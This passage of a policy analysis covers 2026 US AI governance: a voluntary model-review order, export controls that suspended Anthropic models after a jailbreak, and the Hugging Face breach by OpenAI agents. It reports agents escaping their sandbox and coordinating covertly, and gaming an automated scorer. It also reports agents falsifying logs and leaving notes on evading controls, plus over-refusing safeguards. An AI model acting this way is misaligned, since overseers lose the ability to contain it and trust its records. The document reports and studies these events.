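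Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The compulsory parts of the order applied to federal agencies. Within 30 days CISA had to issue directives on defending civilian government networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with companies that volunteered to check the flaws that AI finds and coordinate repairs. The Attorney General was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

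### The argument over voluntary review

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. BGR, a lobbying firm, called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" but expected some disagreement about the 30-day period. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reported that companies had argued a 90-day period would slow their product releases. A long delay matters because a rival may release a better product within weeks.

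There is also a practical case for a voluntary framework. The government could start at once, without a vote in Congress or a lawsuit over its powers, and the developers with the most capable models had already agreed to testing. Graham had told the House committee that CAISI's tests gave Anthropic important security information and let it launch models faster and with more confidence. Companies may share more information with an agency that cannot use it to stop a release. The 35 House members had asked for a voluntary framework too, so the preference was not limited to industry.

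Critics doubted that the order would change much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the order largely extended to more agencies what the main developers were already doing with CAISI. It also questioned the choice of the Treasury to run the clearinghouse, because most of the government's computer security experts work elsewhere. The House members had wanted CISA to lead that work.

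Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had the opposite worry. He called the order's voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and feared that officials would use such open-ended arrangements to gain control over other aspects of AI, including what models may output. The law firm Arnold & Porter gave this concern some support, noting that the order did not specify what would happen to a company that declined to take part, which left agencies room to create incentives. The firm considered the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI, because classified review of frontier models had survived the lobbying.

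CSIS describes the immediate effect better, because no developer had a new duty on 3 June. Arnold & Porter identifies a change that could matter later. CAISI's agreements let the Commerce Department test models, whereas the order brought in the NSA and let officials help choose who would use a model first.

Under either reading, the main weakness of a voluntary framework is that it depends on the developers who least need persuading. Anthropic had held back Mythos on its own initiative. The House members had asked officials to plan for an American company that released a similar model with weak safeguards, and for foreign or freely downloadable models with the same abilities. Under the framework, the government could not compel such a company to submit to a review, and the developers of the foreign or downloadable models had little reason to volunteer.

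### What the briefings changed

The Mythos announcement is the most likely cause of the order. Hassett named the model when he explained the plan, and said it was the first of a kind for which the government had to "build a system". Insurance Journal reported that the announcement sped up AI policy work that officials had already begun. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for national security tests of frontier models and for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities. As Kingdon's theory would predict, officials had proposed much of what they put in the June order before the announcement gave them a reason to act.

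The evidence that the classified briefings influenced the executive order is much weaker. The staff who attended had no part in drafting the order, and neither the order nor Hassett's reported remarks mention the briefings. The companies' direct contacts with the White House are more likely to have influenced the order, since Wiles met Amodei and OpenAI briefed officials there in the same month. But what Amodei and OpenAI said is not public, so no particular clause can be traced to either meeting.

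Axios reported that the jailbreaking demonstration gave members new urgency about regulating AI. This is plausible for Pfluger. Ogles had already told the December hearing, "If we don't get this right, we are screwed", so the demonstration may have given him only a vivid example. His subcommittee scheduled another hearing, on frontier models and AI agents, for 4 June, after the briefings, but the committee had also held several hearings on AI and national security before them.

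The order's provisions on testing, the clearinghouse and defenders' access to tools correspond to Graham's three proposals from December. This is weak evidence that he influenced the order, because the Action Plan and CAISI's existing work had already dealt with many of the same subjects. The letter of 13 May cannot have started the process, since Hassett had described the planned order a week earlier. It may have reassured officials that a voluntary framework had support in both parties.

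The lobbying of 21 May had the most visible effect of any intervention. Trump cancelled the signing that day, and twelve days later he signed a version with the review period cut by two-thirds, which met the industry's main complaint. CSIS thought the cut was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials worried about slowing American companies. Trump dislikes regulation and might have asked for changes anyway, but the lobbyists had an advantage over the House committee because they reached him while he was still considering the text.

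## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

Executive Order 14409 let AI developers decide whether to show the government their models. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide the same evening. Congress had no part in the decision. Commerce lifted the restriction after 18 days, in return for promises that no statute required Anthropic to make.

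### A way past the safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Officials had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

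Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing companies, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, according to press accounts collected in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*. This was a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, except that it went to the executive branch instead of Congress. Outsiders could sound the alarm because Anthropic had put the model on sale.

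Officials and Anthropic describe the next few hours differently. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and acted "reluctantly" when the company refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said the controls came within two hours of that refusal (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Another senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to a report published two days after the order (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

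In its announcement that evening, Anthropic did not mention a request to withdraw the model. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and it called the affair a misunderstanding. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic would have had reason to refuse if it thought the finding was trivial, and its refusal would have alarmed officials who thought the finding was serious.

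### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

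Export-control lawyers call this document an "is informed" letter. It lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, even if no published rule requires one. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in every country.

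The procedure also let BIS act quickly. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named this danger but did not tell Anthropic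 what officials had found in Fable 5.

Americans were still formally allowed to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since a customer's location does not reveal their citizenship. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The only safe course was to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic's older models remained available.

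### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's legal basis was uncertain because Anthropic's customers never receive the model itself. They send requests to computers that Anthropic controls and get answers back. Sending a foreigner the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would probably count as releasing technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to the recipient's home country. But BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works.

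BIS had also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

The government's best counterargument is that access might pass on some of the technology through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of extracting its models' abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether this is enough, because programmers can also reconstruct source code from finished software with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished software.

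The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to Commerce. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he judged the legal authority "plausible" but the facts murky. He suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make other controlled items. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, so Commerce's order took full effect at once even though its legal basis was unsettled. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to undo.

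### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model it tested could also reproduce the code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic had also set its classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it argued that Amazon's technique had only bypassed refusals within that margin.

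Many security specialists opposed the restrictions. On 14 June more than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift them. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted by IAPP. A researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings said the team behind them had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to the R Street Institute.

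In July, Kessler defended the decision to Representative Pramila Jayapal, who had asked about Jassy's warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said it was based on an official evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The law firm Mayer Brown criticized the legal reasoning but thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

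The public evidence on this jailbreak favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Officials had a better case for a broader concern, because Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak and Fable 5 was available to the general public. But that concern applied equally on 9 June, when the model went on sale after government testing.

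Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Just Security noted that the order's secrecy encouraged such speculation. The administration's treatment of OpenAI later that month is evidence that retaliation was not the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no such quarrel but also had to hold back a model. War on the Rocks argued that, whatever the motive and even if officials were right about the risk, they had no trusted procedure for checking one company's claim about another's product.

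### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order, and Lutnick regularly called the company. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first, despite its weaker safeguards, because officials could approve its users individually.

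Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

In the withdrawal letter, which DW describes from a Reuters report, Lutnick recorded three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The company's own announcement was more specific. It promised:

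- early access for government testers to any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Officials and Anthropic had no shared scale on 12 June, when they disagreed about whether the Amazon finding was minor.

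Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Commerce gave no criteria for restoring it. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity resembles a reporting duty, but it applies to one company and has no basis in statute. Yet Anthropic faces a more severe threat for breaking it than the subpoena that enforces the 2022 cyber reporting law, because Commerce had already shown that it could take the company's best products off the market in an evening.

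### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, wanted the company to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

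OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called this a "short-term step" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the 12 June order, so it might have accepted some limits anyway. But it had just seen Anthropic's two newest models suspended, and it made clear in its announcement that it accepted the limited preview as the best route to a wider release.

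### Questions from Congress

Kessler testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July at a budget hearing, where BIS sought to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

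Five Democratic senators made a more detailed request on 3 August in a letter to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but complained that nobody outside it could tell what standard it had applied.

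The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know what level of risk justifies a restriction, which agencies and officials decide, and how those officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked which laws the administration would rely on, including for any model changes that officials requested informally under threat of export controls. They wanted affected companies to have advance notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal.

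They wrote that an executive using powers delegated by Congress must keep it "fully apprised", but they did not ask in any of their nine numbered questions how the administration would notify Congress of a future order. They wanted a statute to settle the matter in the long run.

Much of the letter concerned competition with China. The senators argued that customers who cannot predict whether the government will suddenly cut off an American model will build their systems around Chinese ones. This is plausible for foreign companies, which lost access in June without having done anything wrong. As evidence, the senators cited a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but that reflects investors' hopes and does not show that customers switched.

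The senators' other example was the July breach of Hugging Face, whose staff used a Chinese model for the investigation because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the developers' safeguards, not a government order, but the senators argued that developers were overcorrecting out of fear of the government. Anthropic's new classifier partly supports that argument, since the company added it to restore access to Fable 5 and it blocked more legitimate work.

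The senators were in the minority party and could not compel an answer. The 30 days ran out in early September. On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for documents on the review framework, including its legal basis and the companies taking part. The White House said it had completed the framework a month earlier (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Officials may have told the senators more privately, but the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so they had not obtained the public standards they wanted.

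### Voluntary review or licensing

The administration says reviews are voluntary for developers. The June executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and no published rule requires a developer to seek permission before releasing a model. Kessler told the House committee that the order was the current framework for new releases.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He adds that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He made the fuller argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licensing system, he wrote, but officials now influenced what standards a model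 had to meet, who got it first and when the public could have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June.

Kessler himself provided the best evidence for Conner's view. When Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. In October, Michael also agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Anthropic's conduct fits this view too, since on 30 June it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5, even though no licence requirement remained.

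"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what developers of models with Mythos-like hacking abilities face. The June cases are weaker evidence of how officials would treat a small developer or a less capable model. Officials also could not use a similar letter to recall a model that people had already downloaded.

A licensing law could give developers more protection than they had in June. The 1938 drug law, for example, specified what manufacturers had to submit, set a deadline for officials and provided a right of appeal. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and Commerce had no deadline for its decision. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise wrote on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able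 to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

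## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the inquiries into it

In early July 2026 the Trump administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The same week, AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own, got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. Officials had concentrated on who could use GPT-5.6, but the breach came from tests inside the company. Members of both parties spent the late summer asking OpenAI what had happened. They learned a good deal about the breach, mostly from public reports, and much less about earlier incidents at the company.

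### The breach

OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails to test how well the agents could hack. Some of the agents reached the internet, entered Hugging Face's systems and took data. Hugging Face detected and disrupted the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July, saying it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent was its own, according to the chronology in a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

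A week later OpenAI added that its agents had also compromised accounts on other companies' services. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff had already begun investigating by the time OpenAI contacted the company.

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had broken out during security tests. They reportedly got into the networks of three companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 4 August the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 had twice used real outside accounts or services during its tests, although their tasks did not require it. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, found another case in which models reached the internet after being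 told they had no access. The problem therefore extended beyond one developer or one badly built test environment.

OpenAI's agents first got past the company's internet controls on 26 May, according to Casar (2026), but the public learned of this only after Hugging Face raised the alarm in July. The 2022 incident reporting law was not yet in effect, and would have applied more clearly to Hugging Face than to OpenAI.

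### Monitoring and private meetings

On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, had been briefed on the breach and was monitoring the situation. *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Rozen, 2026) does not identify who briefed him or mention any demand on OpenAI. The export controls that the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic six weeks earlier were poorly suited to cases where a company loses control of its own model during a test.

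Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, to his office in the last week of July. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plans on 27 July but would not disclose the agenda, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang's invitation suggests that Warner wanted to discuss more than the breach.

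Altman was in the Senate on 29 July, mainly to talk about OpenAI's upcoming models. He met Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and told reporters that he had discussed the hack "a little bit" with senators. *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Warner's office still expected to see him, but whether that meeting took place is unconfirmed. The senators may have learned something useful, but the conversations left no public record that other members could use.

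The breach came up in public the next day, at a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI in communications networks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the full committee's senior Democrat, compared it with earlier attacks on telecommunications companies and the pipeline system. "This makes that look like child's play," she said, according to the transcript, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (Cantwell, 2026). The transcript's file name wrongly suggests that the hearing was on 30 June. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Fischer Leads Hearing on AI in Communications Networks* (2026) dates it 30 July, and Cantwell was discussing a disclosure that OpenAI had made the week before.

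Cantwell questioned Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre (Ramzanali, 2026, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*). He wanted the government to have its own biologists and nuclear weapons experts test models before release, and said self-certification by companies was inadequate for the danger. They discussed biological weapons, uranium enrichment and international agreements. Ramzanali had no inside knowledge of the breach, and the exchange gave senators arguments for regulation but no new facts about OpenAI.

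On 31 July Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, jointly asked Altman for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that the agents had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in real time. They also noted that guardrails can hinder the people defending a network, as they had hindered Hugging Face's staff.

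Ogles and Ramirez set no deadline and listed no questions. A briefing would have let them ask about sensitive details in private, and Ogles could have used the majority's powers if OpenAI refused. It is also unconfirmed whether OpenAI gave the briefing. At the end of September, the company mentioned dozens of recent meetings with members of both parties but did not name the members. The briefing could have been one of those meetings.

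### Twenty-three questions

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California wrote to OpenAI with a more detailed request. They asked it to publish its logs of the incident and answer 23 questions by 24 August. Ramirez signed this letter too, but no Republican did. In a separate letter, 22 signatories asked Anthropic about its own agents' escapes and the precautions it had since introduced.

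Many of the 23 questions had several parts. The first had eight, covering when the agent began its test, when it got into Hugging Face, when OpenAI found out and what data the models had kept. The members also asked which models OpenAI had used, how it had monitored them, what instructions it had given them and whether anyone had warned the company of the risk. They ended by asking what OpenAI still did not know.

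The members also asked about matters beyond the Hugging Face breach, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and how often in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its limits. They asked about a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters had also reported that an agent left notes on how other agents could escape OpenAI's controls, and the members asked for a description of every such case.

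One of the best-prepared questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. OpenAI had rated a model a high cybersecurity risk but released it in February without certain safeguards that the framework prescribed. It justified this by saying that the model could not work independently for long periods, though it acknowledged that it lacked good tests of that ability. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar asked what OpenAI would do now that its agents had clearly shown this ability.

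Other questions were less useful for finding out what had happened. The members asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" it would not happen again, which no developer could honestly promise. They also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before such guardrails existed. That is a reasonable question for a chief executive, but the answer would only state the company's intentions.

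### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI chose when to release information. It presented at the Black Hat security conference in early August and published a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had invited them to investigate.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a much larger event than the House members had asked about. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

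Many of these agents had received exercises that a fault in the test made impossible. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and divided up the work on the message board. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. In August the House members had described an agent hunting for test answers at a company that might hold them. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and had already found a way to produce the answers themselves.

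The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. This complicated the House members' request for the logs as evidence of what the agents had done, because the agents had altered parts of them.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two but invited them back twice, partly because they had complained that their data were incomplete. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and the message board. They took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. They called OpenAI forthcoming and thought the arrangement set an excellent precedent.

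OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This is why Casar described a period of more than two weeks, while Fortune and Senator Richard Blumenthal described one week. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had run its internal investigation, or its plans for repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check it.

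OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the analysis, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Because the transcripts were so long, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents often made mistakes.

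These limits give little reason to doubt the central findings. The investigators had a large volume of the agents' messages and reasoning, and they reported unflattering facts about the company that had given them access. But their evidence came from a narrow period, so they could not establish how often such things happened at OpenAI.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. Such an inquiry would resemble the Kemeny Commission's into Three Mile Island. But METR and Redwood had no legal power to demand any of this, and could see only what OpenAI agreed to share.

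### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the House members on 31 August, a week after their deadline. According to Casar, it pointed them to its Black Hat presentation, its online post, the METR and Redwood analysis, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. OpenAI did not release the logs.

These publications answered some of the August questions. They described the sequence of events and why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They also showed that OpenAI had missed chances to stop the agents, which was relevant to the fifth question, about when it could have halted the breach. Its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued.

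Casar replied on 2 September that the response was insufficient. He identified nine subjects on which he said OpenAI had not answered:

| Subject | Question in August | OpenAI's response, according to Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Data and login details that the models took | 1 | No account of what they kept or where it went |
| Number of times models reached the internet without permission | 4 | Acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but gave no count |
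| Guardrails against a repetition, and work on self-improving AI | 7 | No answer |
| Disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests | 8 | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| The models' danger rating and required safeguards | 11 | No answer |
| Instructions and scoring rules given to the models | 12 | Described but not released |
| Models exceeding their limits in the past year, and whom OpenAI told | 13 | No answer |
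| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action | 18 | No answer |
| Information given to police or government agencies | 21 | Named no agency |

Casar gave the nine subjects as examples and asked for complete answers to all the August questions by 15 September, so OpenAI may not have fully answered the other 14. For instance, his list leaves out the question about safeguards for more independent models, but he did not say that OpenAI had answered it.

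The list still shows where OpenAI was least forthcoming. Four of the nine subjects concern other tests or the company's wider record: unauthorised internet access, disconnected monitoring, models exceeding their limits, and whether OpenAI had found everything. METR had listed whether there was a broader pattern as an open question. It is odd that OpenAI didn't answer on government contacts, because the White House had already said that Kratsios received a briefing. Someone other than OpenAI may have briefed him, or the company may have chosen not to mention it.

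Casar was harsher about the outside investigation than its results justify. He called it "six days of supervised access" for "hand-picked investigators" and stressed that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Those points are accurate, but his figures for the size of the attack came from the same investigation. His stronger complaint was that the dates it covered excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and anything that happened inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

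In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar also complained that Anthropic's reply had not fully answered most of the questions. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had released no logs and had not said how many times in the past year its models had acted outside their limits, a figure that would have helped lawmakers judge how common such incidents were.

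In September, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans defended the company's response, telling the Associated Press, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). He said the report also covered how the company was strengthening its security. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models until it completed security work. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts.

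This defence is persuasive about the July breach. OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts, though Casar's letter alone could not have forced it to give them any. It also had good reasons not to publish every log, since the logs contained commercial secrets and probably hacking techniques that others could copy. Members could have asked to read them in confidence. But a detailed report on one breach does not cover the other incidents OpenAI was asked about, and it had the records to answer several of those questions with a number or a yes or no.

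### The September letters

Two days after Casar's follow-up, Reuters reported another incident of the kind the House members had asked about. In May, OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board. Irwin (2026) notes in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI officials had reportedly known about the takeover for weeks without disclosing it. The news gave lawmakers reason to distrust the company's account while it was telling them to rely on its published reports.

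Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent Altman seven questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. The Senate was in recess until 14 September, so letters were the easiest way for senators to respond. Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on the abandoned German site. He asked for a list of every website and channel that OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate, and a description of all their escapes. He also asked when the company had learned about the other sites and why it had not disclosed them.

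In August, the House members mostly wrote about "the agent" and asked how one escape had happened. By September, lawmakers knew from the new findings that hundreds of agents had worked together, and they asked how long this had gone on and whether OpenAI had limited what outsiders could learn. Blumenthal asked whether the company had refused METR and Redwood any information, why it had chosen such a short period, and whether it had shown them data on the German site. He also asked when OpenAI had informed the safety committee that advises its board.

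Blumenthal was also concerned about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. OpenAI had disclosed that it was harder to monitor than earlier models. The METR and Redwood investigators had depended on the agents' written reasoning to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. If later models put less of their reasoning into readable words, outsiders will find the next such incident harder to reconstruct, even with full access to the logs.

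Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a formal investigation the same week. His letter to Altman was dated 9 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*, and the Associated Press reported the investigation the next day. Hawley chaired the disaster management subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents about the breach and OpenAI's internal procedures, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

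Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken stronger action once its staff knew that agents were misbehaving. This criticism and OpenAI's position that it did not know about the attack on Hugging Face can both be true, because the company had received warnings about the agents in June and early July, before the attack began. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had removed important details from its report.

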